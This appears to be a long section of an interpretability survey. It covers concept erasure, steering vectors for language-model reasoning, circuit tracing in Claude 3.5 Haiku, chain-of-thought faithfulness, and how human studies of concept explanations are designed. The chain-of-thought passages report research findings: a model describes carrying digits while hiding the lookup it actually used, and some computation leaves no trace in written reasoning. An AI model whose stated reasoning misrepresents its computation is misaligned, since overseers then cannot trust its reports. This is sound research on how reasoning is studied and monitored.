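*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates the procedure on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. It uses the shortcut's labels to select features, which a language model then filters in place of the human judge. Scores before and after filtering correlated at 0.81, and the judge rated most of the selected features as interpretable. In this version, the judge's interpretation of the features seems to add little once the labels have been used to select them.

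*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses the biographies again to test a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. Faster methods make large models easier to edit, but the shortcut in this test is still gender, which the researchers knew about from the start. A harder test would be to give people a classifier without telling them its shortcut and see whether they delete the right features.

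## Does steering a language model by a concept repair its reasoning?

SHIFT and the projection methods take something out of a representation, whereas steering puts something in. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each layer computes a representation of every token. To steer a model towards politeness, say, a developer averages its representations of polite replies at one layer, subtracts the average for rude replies, and adds the result while the model is writing. If h is a representation and v is the difference between the averages, the edited representation is

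h′ = h + α v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v and α sets the strength of the push. The difference v is called a steering vector, and it is a concept activation vector computed without a probe. The model's parameters stay the same. But a developer who adds v on every input has in effect given the model a new rule, which has to pass the same tests as any other correction.

### When the difference is the answer

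Yuan and Vlachos steered small language models that missed contradictions. Each question gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model writes out its reasoning before answering "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise or "contradiction" if the premise rules it out. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters, almost always answered "entailment", so it got 99.7% of 11,427 entailments right and none of 4,957 contradictions.

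According to the paper's appendix, the steering vector came from 100 contradictions that the model got right when the prompt included worked examples and 100 that it got wrong. The model answered "contradiction" in every success and "entailment" in every failure, so the two sets differed in answer as well as correctness.

Suppose a toy model represents each question with two numbers. The first is 1 if the model has detected a conflict and 0 if it hasn't. The second is 1 if it is about to answer "contradiction" and −1 if it is about to answer "entailment". The failures, which are missed contradictions, are at (0, −1). If the worked examples only made the model more likely to answer "contradiction", the successes are at (0, 1), and the difference, scaled to length one, is (0, 1). Steering with a strength of 1.5 then moves a missed contradiction from (0, −1) to (0, 0.5), which corrects the answer,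 but it moves a correctly answered entailment to the same point and makes that answer wrong. The first number stays at 0 in both cases. Even if the successes did involve detecting the conflict, which would put them at (1, 1), the difference would be (1, 2), which points more towards changing the answer than towards detecting the conflict.

Yuan and Vlachos added the vector at layer 13 of 16, leaving only three layers to process it. A model computes a score for every possible next token from the last layer's output h, as hW + b, where W and b are fixed. Adding αv to h (with v of length one) adds αvW to the scores, which is the same for every question. The three remaining layers make the effect of steering at layer 13 only approximately constant, but it still closely resembles adding a constant to the toy X-ray classifier's score.

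The steering vector was first applied only to the kinds of question whose right answer was "contradiction", a restriction called gating. Models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek) then got 100% of these target questions right, with no loss of accuracy on other questions. This result doesn't show that steering repaired the models' reasoning, because gating requires knowing which questions have the answer "contradiction", and anyone who knows that could answer them all correctly without a model.

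### The cross-rule transfer test

To find out what the vector does without this help, Yuan and Vlachos propose a test with four steps.

1. Find related rules that the unedited model already handles, with at least 95% accuracy. They must use the same answer labels.

2. Apply the vector to every question about those rules.

3. Measure how much accuracy falls and which wrong answers appear.

4. If accuracy stays at 95% or more, count the edit as a repair. If it falls and the errors are mostly the label that the edit was meant to encourage, count it as a label override.

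The test is useful because the labels are shared. If an edit pushed the model towards answering "contradiction", checking that it can still answer trivia questions would not reveal this, because that word is almost never the answer to a trivia question.

After the edit, the Llama model's accuracy on 500 entailments fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and its false contradictions rose from 2 to 298. Five different samples of questions gave almost the same result, as did a vector computed by another standard method (44.2%). On MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs, a vector built from the model's failures there cut accuracy from at least 95% to 35.4% on relations the model had handled well.

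This is strong evidence of an override at the strength used, but the paper is inconsistent about weaker steering. The text says that no strength recovered the contradictions without ruining the entailments, but the results table gives 100% on the original benchmark for strengths between 0.25 and 1, without gating. An appendix seems to say that these figures cover only contradictions, although the unsteered figure in the same column, 69.6%, covers both labels. If the 100% also covers both, weaker steering corrected the contradictions without ruining the entailments. That still wouldn't show that the model's logic had changed, because adding the same push to every example could produce a perfect score if the model already leaned further towards "contradiction" on the real contradictions than on the entailments, but not far enough to give that answer. It would mean, however, that the collapse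 to 40.4% was partly due to the strength of the steering.

A repair also has to work on the failing rules without gating, because an edit that does nothing would pass the test by keeping accuracy at 99.6%.

### Four controls

The first control replaces steering with a cruder method, adding 3 directly to the score of the desired label. With gating, this also gave 100%. Yuan and Vlachos then compared the two methods without gating on three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 questions each, and the accuracies were identical. On all three, Llama's answers went from all "entailment" to all "contradiction". Its accuracy fell from 71% to 29% on one benchmark and from 54% to 46% on another. On the third it stayed at 50%, although every answer had changed. The researchers had tuned the constant to match the effect of steering, but the close match in answers still suggests that the vector did little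 more than raise the desired label's score.

For the second control, Yuan and Vlachos shuffled which examples counted as successes and recomputed the vector. The new vector still corrected the answer for every missed contradiction, while random vectors of the same length had no effect. They infer that even the shuffled vector lies along the direction of the answer. This is surprising, because shuffling should leave two sets with nearly equal averages, and the small remaining difference could point towards either label. They concede that the link between success and label limits what this control can show.

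For the third control, Yuan and Vlachos fitted a linear map from Llama's representations to those of Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct and steered Qwen with the mapped vector. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, and a random map had no such effect. They conclude that the two models represent the answer labels similarly. That is plausible, but if the models shared a direction for noticing contradictions, it would presumably transfer too.

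In the fourth test, they steered Llama at layer 2, before most of the model's computation. Accuracy rose only from 63.4% to 78.9%, and 3,465 correct answers became wrong. This fits the idea that the vector works by acting close to the output.

A smaller check is more convincing than any of these. Adding the vector only when the model wrote its final label gave the full 100%, while adding it only when the model wrote out its reasoning gave 0%. The vector's effect therefore did not come through the written reasoning.

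### How far the result reaches

Only the Llama model went through the full test, because Qwen got just 45.2% of the entailments right before steering and the test required 95%. Qwen's vector pushed towards "entailment", which cut its false contradictions from 270 to 129 and raised accuracy to 74.2%. Yuan and Vlachos present this as supporting evidence, since both models' vectors seem to push towards a label. But a push towards "entailment" should make Qwen worse at contradictions, and the paper doesn't explain how Qwen reached 100% on them with gated steering.

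A DeepSeek model rarely gave its answer in the required form, and steering raised its accuracy from 0% to 100% on two of the other benchmarks. Yuan and Vlachos say the vector forced the model to output a label that happened to be correct. But on one of these benchmarks, half the answers were "entailment" and half were "contradiction", so giving the same label every time would score only 50%. The steered model must have been telling the cases apart, and the vector may simply have got it to give its answers in the required form.

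The study covers 18 models with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Twelve of them detected fewer than 1% of the contradictions, but five of those twelve got less than 5% of all questions right, so they had trouble with more than contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos did not measure the angle between the steering vector and the direction of the labels, which would test their explanation directly. They suggest ways to build better vectors, such as balancing the labels in the two sets, but did not try them. The result therefore shows how steering can fail, but doesn't establish that it always fails.

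### Changing a step on the way to the answer

An edit can also change an intermediate step and let the model compute the rest from it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". The model could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

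The researchers built a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features, many of which people can interpret, and traced how the features influenced one another. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". They then tested this account on the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, while suppressing "capital" left "Texas" largely unaffected. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

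This differs from a label override because the edit supplied only the state, and the model produced the capital. However, "California" features might promote "Sacramento" whatever the question is. Asking the edited model for the state's largest city would test this, since the answer should be "Los Angeles" if the model is using the state to work out its answer. The suppression results are some evidence against this alternative, because without the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

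The experiment shows that the model used an intermediate step that people can name and change. The edit changed a right answer to a wrong one, so it doesn't show a repair. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. They chose their examples from successes, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. To correct a real error this way, a developer would first need to find the faulty step, then show that the edit helps on other questions that involve that step.

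### Doubt, or the word "wait"

Reasoning models, which write at length before answering, often stop to check their work with phrases like "Wait, let me verify". Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried to control this by editing a description of the model's state. The method uses two further networks. One turns a representation into a few paragraphs of text, the last of which predicts what the model will write next. The other turns text back into a representation. If e is the description, T(e) is the edited description and R is the second network, the steering vector is

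δ = R(T(e)) − R(e)

The "doubt" edit replaces the prediction with one that the model will write "Wait, let me double-check that," and the "continue" edit replaces it with one of an ordinary next step. Vitenko applied each edit to Qwen3-1.7B at single paragraph breaks in 200 solutions to math problems and counted how often the next paragraph began by expressing doubt.

| Added at the paragraph break | Doubt where "Wait" came next | Doubt where an ordinary paragraph came next |
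|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.5% | 8.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | 94.1% | 6.5% |
| Edit towards continuing | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 96.7% | 35.1% |

The random vectors make this a well-controlled result. A general disturbance wouldn't explain why the direction of the change follows the meaning of the edited text.

But a paragraph counted as doubt if its first sentence contained one of 13 English words or phrases, including "Wait", and the doubt edit names that word. The edit could have made the model more likely to write "Wait" without making it more likely to find a mistake. All 200 solutions reached the right answer, so there were few mistakes to find.

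A model can use doubt words without checking its work, and it can check without using them. When Vitenko banned these words, the model in one example kept checking in Chinese. In 1,000 other solutions, only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt turned a wrong answer into a right one, while 41% began and ended with the right answer. Most of the rest stayed wrong.

Adding more doubt didn't clearly help either. Vitenko averaged the continue edits from 35 places in one solution into a single vector and reversed it. At low strength, the reversed vector raised the number of doubtful paragraphs per solution from 28.7 to 53.2, but accuracy changed by −0.6 points, with a margin of about 3 points either way. The average of the doubt edits from the same 35 places added no doubt. Vitenko suggests that the model was already about to express doubt at those places, so the edit had little to add.

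Removing doubt changes more than a solution's wording. The averaged continue vector shortened solutions to school-level problems by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by between 3 and 7 points in models of four sizes. Some of the lost checks were probably useful, although the steering had other side effects, such as making the smallest model switch into Chinese in 37% of its attempts. Vitenko also compared this vector with an ordinary steering vector that removed about as many doubtful paragraphs. The continue vector shortened the median solution by 55%, and the ordinary vector shortened it by 27%.

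Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Reasoning Theater* that doubt expressed without steering is more than wording. They trained probes to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models from their representations partway through the written reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. It was less clear whether they occurred at the same moment as the shifts.

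So natural doubt tends to accompany real changes in the model, but this doesn't carry over to induced doubt. The 35.1% shows that the edit controls expressed doubt. To show that it controls reasoning, one could apply it just after a wrong step and just after a right one, and see whether the model corrects the wrong step more often than after a random edit.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Such edits would be easier to judge if a model's written reasoning fully recorded its computation. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the steps in a faithful record must affect the answer, the answer must depend on them, and they must include every cause that matters, though they can omit minor details. The paper also lists sound logic as a requirement, but notes that a faithful account of bad reasoning would be unsound.

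One of the paper's examples of an incomplete account comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition features with features that work like a lookup table, including one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, but didn't mention the lookup. The model gave this explanation after answering, and such explanations may be less reliable than reasoning it writes on its way to an answer.

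Written reasoning can also come too late to affect the answer. On fairly easy questions that mostly require recall, Boppana and colleagues could read the final answer from the model's representations long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions the gap was much smaller, and for one of the two models, a probe of the representations and a reader of the text got better at predicting the answer at nearly the same rate. Written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) found no early readable answers in a 7-billion-parameter model, but doesn't treat this as a contradiction. Boppana and colleagues had found that answers become readable later in smaller models.

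Even when a step matters, its wording may not reveal it. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure a step's importance as

P(final answer | text up to and including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

The researchers estimate the probability of reaching the final answer from each step by having the model finish its response many times from that point. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of a point. The first remark didn't change the probability of reaching its final answer, but the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% because it led the model to discover a sign error. Language models that judged the steps from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Further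 training helped a lot on responses with wrong answers, but much less on those with right ones.

Some computation leaves no readable trace. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) had 13 leading models answer questions immediately, with or without meaningless text before the answer, such as a fixed list of animals. The text was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them, yet it raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from extra text changing what the model attends to, not from additional computation.

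For steering, this means that better-looking reasoning after an edit is weak evidence of a repair, and that unchanged reasoning doesn't rule one out.

### Supplying the missing facts

Written reasoning can still suggest where a model goes wrong, and an intervention can then test the suggestion. *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) did this with chemistry questions. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, states an observed effect, and offers four explanations that point to different parts of the picture. GPT-5.4 got 140 of 600 questions wrong. A chemist read its reasoning and sorted the errors. In 10 the model had misread the structure, in 30 it lacked some chemical knowledge, and in 100 it had the facts but chose the wrong feature as the main cause.

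Chen and colleagues then asked the same questions with extra text in the prompt. One text described the structural features in all four options, and another gave the chemistry linking each feature to the effect. Neither text ranked the options. The table shows how many of the originally missed questions GPT-5.4 now answered correctly.

| Type of error | Same prompt | Structure added | Knowledge added | Both added |
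|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread structure | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Missing knowledge | 5 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Wrong feature held responsible | 14 of 100 | 17 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 19 of 100 |

Correct descriptions of the structure raised success on perception errors from 20% to 80%, while chemical knowledge helped little. Errors from missing knowledge showed the reverse, with chemical knowledge helping much more than descriptions. This is good evidence that the chemist's categories describe real differences between the errors, even though they came from the model's own account. There were only 10 perception errors, but a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, had 60 and showed the same pattern, with success rising from 15% to 70%.

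Supplying both texts corrected only slightly more of the errors about which feature is responsible than a plain rerun did. Success rose from 14% to 19%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ten answers that were wrong in the rerun became right, and five that were right became wrong. Some of these questions may be debatable, since at most four of eight experts chose the official answer on the questions behind 10 of the 100 errors. On most of the others, a majority of experts agreed with the official answer without seeing the source.

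Adding text to a prompt doesn't edit the model's internals, so these results aren't direct evidence about steering. But they match the pattern in bottleneck models, where supplying correct concept values fixes errors of perception but not of inference.

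## What can a small case study show about agreement with human reasoning?

In the chemistry test, how one person sorted the errors predicted which extra text would correct them. Claims that an edit has made a network reason more like people often rest on less evidence, such as a few worked images or a survey of volunteers. Such claims can also be ambiguous, because "agreement with human reasoning" has at least three meanings. A network and a person might give the same answers, treat the same cues as important, or respond the same way when someone changes a cue.

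### Same answers, same cues, same responses

In the toy X-ray data, the original classifier and a doctor who diagnoses by the lesion alone agree on 950 of the 1,000 patients, and both give the lesion some weight. But changing the lesion changes only the doctor's answer, so their agreement doesn't show that they reason the same way.

Matching answers are the easiest evidence of shared reasoning to collect, but also the weakest. Two judges who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) whatever their reasons. People who see the model's answer may also copy it. In the skin study by Furby and colleagues, the model classified about 70% of the photographs correctly, but doctors' answers matched its label 81.8% of the time on photographs where they changed no concepts. The researchers interpreted this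 as too much trust, though the doctors may have left the concepts unchanged when the model looked right.

In the Blackjack results, agreement was 86.7% where players changed concepts and 77.1% where they didn't. But a match with any label the model gave, before or after the changes, counted as agreement, so players who made changes had more chances to match. Better evidence would come from people who answer without seeing the model's answer, on cases where good and bad reasons lead to different answers.

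To compare a model's cues with people's, researchers need a list of cues from people who haven't seen the model's explanation, and a faithful attribution from the model. The attribution can depend heavily on the pictures used to compute it. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled pictures. The top concepts for "cornfield" were field, plant, sky and streetlight with one collection, and tire, sky, dog, water and signboard with the other. For 32 concepts, the concept activation vectors from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Someone comparing the classifier's cues with a farmer's would find much more agreement using the first collection.

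People also disagree with one another, and Furby and colleagues cite earlier work in which the concepts people identified in samples varied widely. The level of agreement between two people is therefore a more sensible target for a network than perfect agreement with one person.

Changing a cue and comparing how people's answers and the network's answers change comes closest to comparing their reasoning, if reasoning means what the answers depend on. This requires showing both people and the network two versions of each picture that differ only in the cue.

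### The sword lily

The best-known worked example of CBM-HNMU, the method that distils an edited concept model into a network, is a photograph of a sword lily that the original network classified as a bougainvillea. For sword lilies, the method deleted several phrases, including "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", which Xiong and colleagues judged to describe the third most important part CRAFT had extracted. After the edit, the network classified the photograph correctly, and the importance of that part had fallen from 0.11 to 0.05. Xiong and colleagues base their claim that the method aligns human and network reasoning directly on this case.

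Their supplement describes nine such cases, one for each combination of three networks and three image collections. Seven come with figures.

| Original error | Feature in the deleted phrase | Importance before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sword lily called bougainvillea | Centre of the flower | 0.11 → 0.05 |
| BAE 146-300 called BAE 146-200 | Colours | 0.22 → 0.18 |
| The same image | Tail | 0.15 → 0.13 |
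| Bougainvillea called Siam tulip | Shade of pink | 0.80 → 0.50 |
| Model B200 called DC-3 | Landing gear | 0.24 → 0.15 |
| Common tern called Forster's tern | Bill | 0.21 → 0.09 |
| MD-87 called MD-80 | Tail | 0.45 → 0.35 |
| White-necked raven called American crow | Head | 0.37 → 0.28 |

These cases support the modest claim that an error can disappear after the edit while the importance of a related cue falls. Every reported figure fell, which is mildly encouraging.

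They can't show how often this happens. Xiong and colleagues drew the examples at random, but only from test images that the edit had already corrected and that involved a confused class. For the sword-lily network, that means a pool of at most 25 images, of which five moved to "sword lily". Errors that survived the edit could not appear among the examples, and neither could right answers that it spoiled. (The pool may be smaller still. The 25 is the sum of the images that left a confused class and those that entered one, and an image that went from bougainvillea to sword lily did both.)

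The cases also don't show that the change in the cue caused the repair. Distillation adjusted the whole network, so the answer and the importance score could each have changed for some other reason. For example, evening out the probabilities can change a close decision without any concept edit. The importance scores may also not be comparable. If the score refers to whichever label the network predicts, then 0.11 is the centre's importance for "bougainvillea" and 0.05 is its importance for "sword lily", and these could differ even in an unedited network.

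The wording of the phrases is another reason to doubt that they match human reasoning. A botanist wouldn't cite a spadix here, because neither plant has one. The phrase for a cowbird mistaken for a crow was "Black webbed foot", but neither bird has webbed feet, and the phrase for the tern began with "A duck". CLIP can score such phrases highly because they loosely match something in the picture, but an informed person wouldn't give them as reasons.

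### What the thirty volunteers rated

Xiong and colleagues also ran a user study to test whether people find the deleted concepts misleading. For each pair of confused classes in the flower, bird and aircraft collections, they sorted the images into ten clusters and kept one image from each. Thirty paid, non-expert volunteers looked at each image with its deleted concept. They rated the concept from 0 to 1 as a cue to the true class, as a cue to the false class, and as a related cue that both classes share. All three average ratings were above 0.5, and those for the true and false class were nearly the same. The researchers conclude that the method targets exactly the hints that mislead both the network and people.

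However, the ratings don't show that the cues misled any of the volunteers, who were asked to rate concepts, not to name the flower. A cue that fits both classes equally well doesn't help to tell them apart. If 80% of sword lilies and 80% of bougainvilleas had a prominent centre, seeing that feature wouldn't change the odds between them. A careful person would ignore it when choosing between the two, so a network misled by it would be reasoning differently from that person.

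This reading gives the edit some support, because setting a concept's weight to zero makes the concept model ignore it, and that is reasonable for a cue that can't tell the classes apart. But the paper reports no ratings for control concepts, such as phrases the method kept or phrases picked at random. "Has petals" would presumably score well as a cue to either flower. If the volunteers would have rated the kept phrases as highly as the deleted ones, their ratings are no evidence that the method deleted the right phrases.

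The study also does not compare the network before and after the edit. The volunteers rated phrases and photographs, which the edit does not change, so their ratings would have been the same even if the distillation had failed completely. The study therefore tests what people think of the concepts but does not test whether the edited network uses them differently.

Other surveys have the same limitation. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) had volunteers rate, from 1 to 5, whether there was a clear causal relationship between an explanation and a model's prediction. The model had classified all the images correctly. A volunteer can judge whether a striped coat is a good reason to answer "zebra", but can't tell by looking whether that was the model's reason.

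### How much can ten good cases rule out?

Suppose an edit fails on a share p of all cases, and someone checks n cases chosen at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean result still allows at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random cases checked, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
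| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

So an edit that fails a quarter of the time could still succeed ten times in a row. The 30 in the user study doesn't belong in this table because it is the number of raters, not cases.

These limits don't apply to cases chosen because the edit succeeded. Suppose a network makes 100 errors and an edit corrects 30 of them. If someone draws ten of the 100 at random, the chance that the edit corrected all ten is about two in a million. If they draw ten from the 30 corrected errors, a perfect result is certain, as it would be even if the edit had corrected only ten errors in total. Choosing at random from the corrected errors doesn't help, because that group contains no failures.

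### More raters don't make up for few concepts

A study can have many participants and still show little about concepts in general. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) started with 21 participants but asked them about only two features of a vision model, one for leafless branches and one for bodies of water, because even two features took people 25 minutes on average. Adding more participants would not have provided evidence about the model's other features.

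The arithmetic is simple if we ignore the tendency of some people to give higher ratings than others. With C randomly chosen concepts and R raters for each, the standard error of the average rating is

√(σ_c²/C + σ_e²/(C × R))

where σ_c is how much concepts differ from one another and σ_e is how much raters differ about the same concept. More raters shrink only the second term. Take σ_c = 0.2 and σ_e = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two concepts with 21 raters each give a standard error of 0.15, and 2,100 raters would lower it only to 0.14. With 200 concepts and just four raters each, it is 0.02.

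*FaCT* (2025) has a design closer to the last of these. It sampled 200 of a model's concepts at random, added 60 from a baseline model, and showed the 200 both with and without attributions. It split the resulting 460 questions among ten groups of participants. Only 38 people gave complete responses, about four per question, but their answers covered far more of the model.

In a pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) checked this trade-off and found that the number of features mattered more for a stable overall score than the number of repetitions per feature. Their main experiments analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people and covered 500 to 1,300 features for each of six vision models. For each image in a fixed set of 559, they tested the three features that mattered most to each model's prediction, so nobody could pick the features that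 looked best.

Even this study has few cases for some of its questions. It found almost no correlation (0.14) between how much a model relies on the same regions as people and how well people can locate its features. That fits the idea that shared regions don't imply shared concepts, but the correlation is based on only six models. With so few models, the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive, and adding participants wouldn't change that.

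### When one case is enough

One case can refute a general claim. Heo and colleagues manipulated a network so that its saliency maps changed but it still used the same parts of the picture, which refutes the idea that a new map always means new reasons. Likewise, if CBM-HNMU made even one right answer wrong, that would refute a claim that it never does harm. Such a case counts even if someone went looking for it, because the claim covers all cases.

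One case can also establish a mechanism if the causal test is decisive. Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" inside a language model, and when it answered "Sacramento", they learned something about how it had handled that question. For the sword lily, a comparable test would increase the amount of the flower-centre part in the edited network's representation until it affected the scores as much as it did before the edit. If this brought the error back, and boosting other parts equally did not, then the centre's weaker influence had kept the answer right. This would be strong evidence about a single photograph, but it wouldn't show whether the same thing explains the other repairs.

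### Testing people's knowledge of the network

Larger human studies test what people have learned from an explanation, not whether it seems right to them. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 people learn from examples and then predict a network's answers, the same kind of test that Fel and colleagues used for CRAFT. They hid the explanations during the predictions. One control group saw no explanations, and another saw maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the network.

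Half the examples of huskies and wolves were ones the network got wrong, so people couldn't predict its answers just by recognising the animal. In the last of three rounds, participants predicted the network's answers 63% of the time without explanations, 61% with the irrelevant maps and 84% with the best kind of saliency map. For kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six kinds of map helped. A study that covered only one of these pairs would have given a misleading impression of how useful the maps are.

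Ramaswamy and colleagues tested concept-based explanations by having 100 people mark which concepts they could see in a picture. The explanation then used these marks to predict which of four scenes the network had chosen. With eight concepts, the prediction was right 64.8% of the time. Another 25 people, who saw example images of each scene instead of marking concepts, were right 60.0% of the time, but results varied so much between participants that this difference means little. With 32 concepts, people found only 56.8% of the concepts present, down from 71.7% with eight, and took more than twice as long.

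The test also favored the explanations, because it used only pictures for which perfect marking would have given the network's answer, according to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). So all the errors came from differences between the concepts people marked in a picture and those assigned to it in the explanation. A survey about plausible phrases would miss this basic kind of disagreement.

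*Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a direct test of cues. The researchers created pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training pictures, colour and block shape were also partly correlated with the label. Because a program drew the pictures, the researchers could change one attribute at a time and measure which ones the network used. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then asked 240 people which of five attributes were relevant to the network.

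Some participants saw a plain grid of pictures sorted by the network's score. Others saw pictures that changed gradually as the score changed, or concepts that an algorithm had extracted and highlighted. The table shows how often each change flipped the network's answer and how often the 192 participants who passed the checks judged the attribute correctly.

| Attribute | Answers flipped | Right with grid | Right with changing pictures | Right with concepts |
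|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | 2.6% | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | about 3.5% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | – | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw the concepts scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Many expected the method to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, which it didn't. The study shows that concept explanations can leave people with false beliefs about a network. But it tested only one network and one way of presenting concepts, without names, so it doesn't show that concept explanations fail in general.

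Changing the background flipped the answer almost as often as changing the block shape did, but it pushed the score up or down at random. Changing the block shape pushed the score in a more consistent direction, so the researchers counted block shape as a cue and the background as noise.

Confidence is a poor substitute for such measurements. In the 2026 study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident when describing the features of a model called DINOv2, but that model came last when people had to point to where a feature would appear. The same study tested an older method, in which people see images that activate a feature strongly and images that barely activate it, then pick which of two new images activates it strongly. When the researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with uninformative ones, people still picked correctly 60.0% of the time for one network and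 53.6% for another, because they could rule out the wrong image without understanding the feature. The first network had looked easier to understand, with a score of 83% against 80%, but subtracting the 60.0% and 53.6% baselines put the second network ahead.

### A better test of the flower edit

A study of CBM-HNMU could borrow from all of these. The researchers would draw test images at random before looking at the results, so that the sample could include both surviving and new errors. They would choose cues from both deleted and kept phrases, and make a second version of each image with only one cue changed. Volunteers who didn't know which phrases the method had deleted would name the flower, each seeing only one version of an image. The networks would classify both versions.

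For each cue c, let h_c be the change in the share of people who give the right answer, and m_c the change in the probability that the network gives to it. The average gap over C cues,

(1/C) Σ_c |m_c − h_c|

measures how differently people and the network respond. Suppose that hiding the flower's centre lowers people's share of right answers by 5 points but raises the original network's probability by 30, a gap of 35. If the edited network's probability rises by only 5, the gap falls to 10. A network retrained after random deletions would have to take the same test. If its gap also fell to about 10, the closer agreement would be due to the retraining and not to the choice of concepts.

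The volunteers would need to know the flowers, since guesses can't serve as a standard for a network. Sixt and colleagues solved this by inventing animals that anyone could learn in a few minutes, but medical images would require doctors. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models instead of volunteers to compare concept explanations at a much larger scale, but notes that this doesn't replace studies with people. Language models could help choose which cues to test, but h_c has to come from people.
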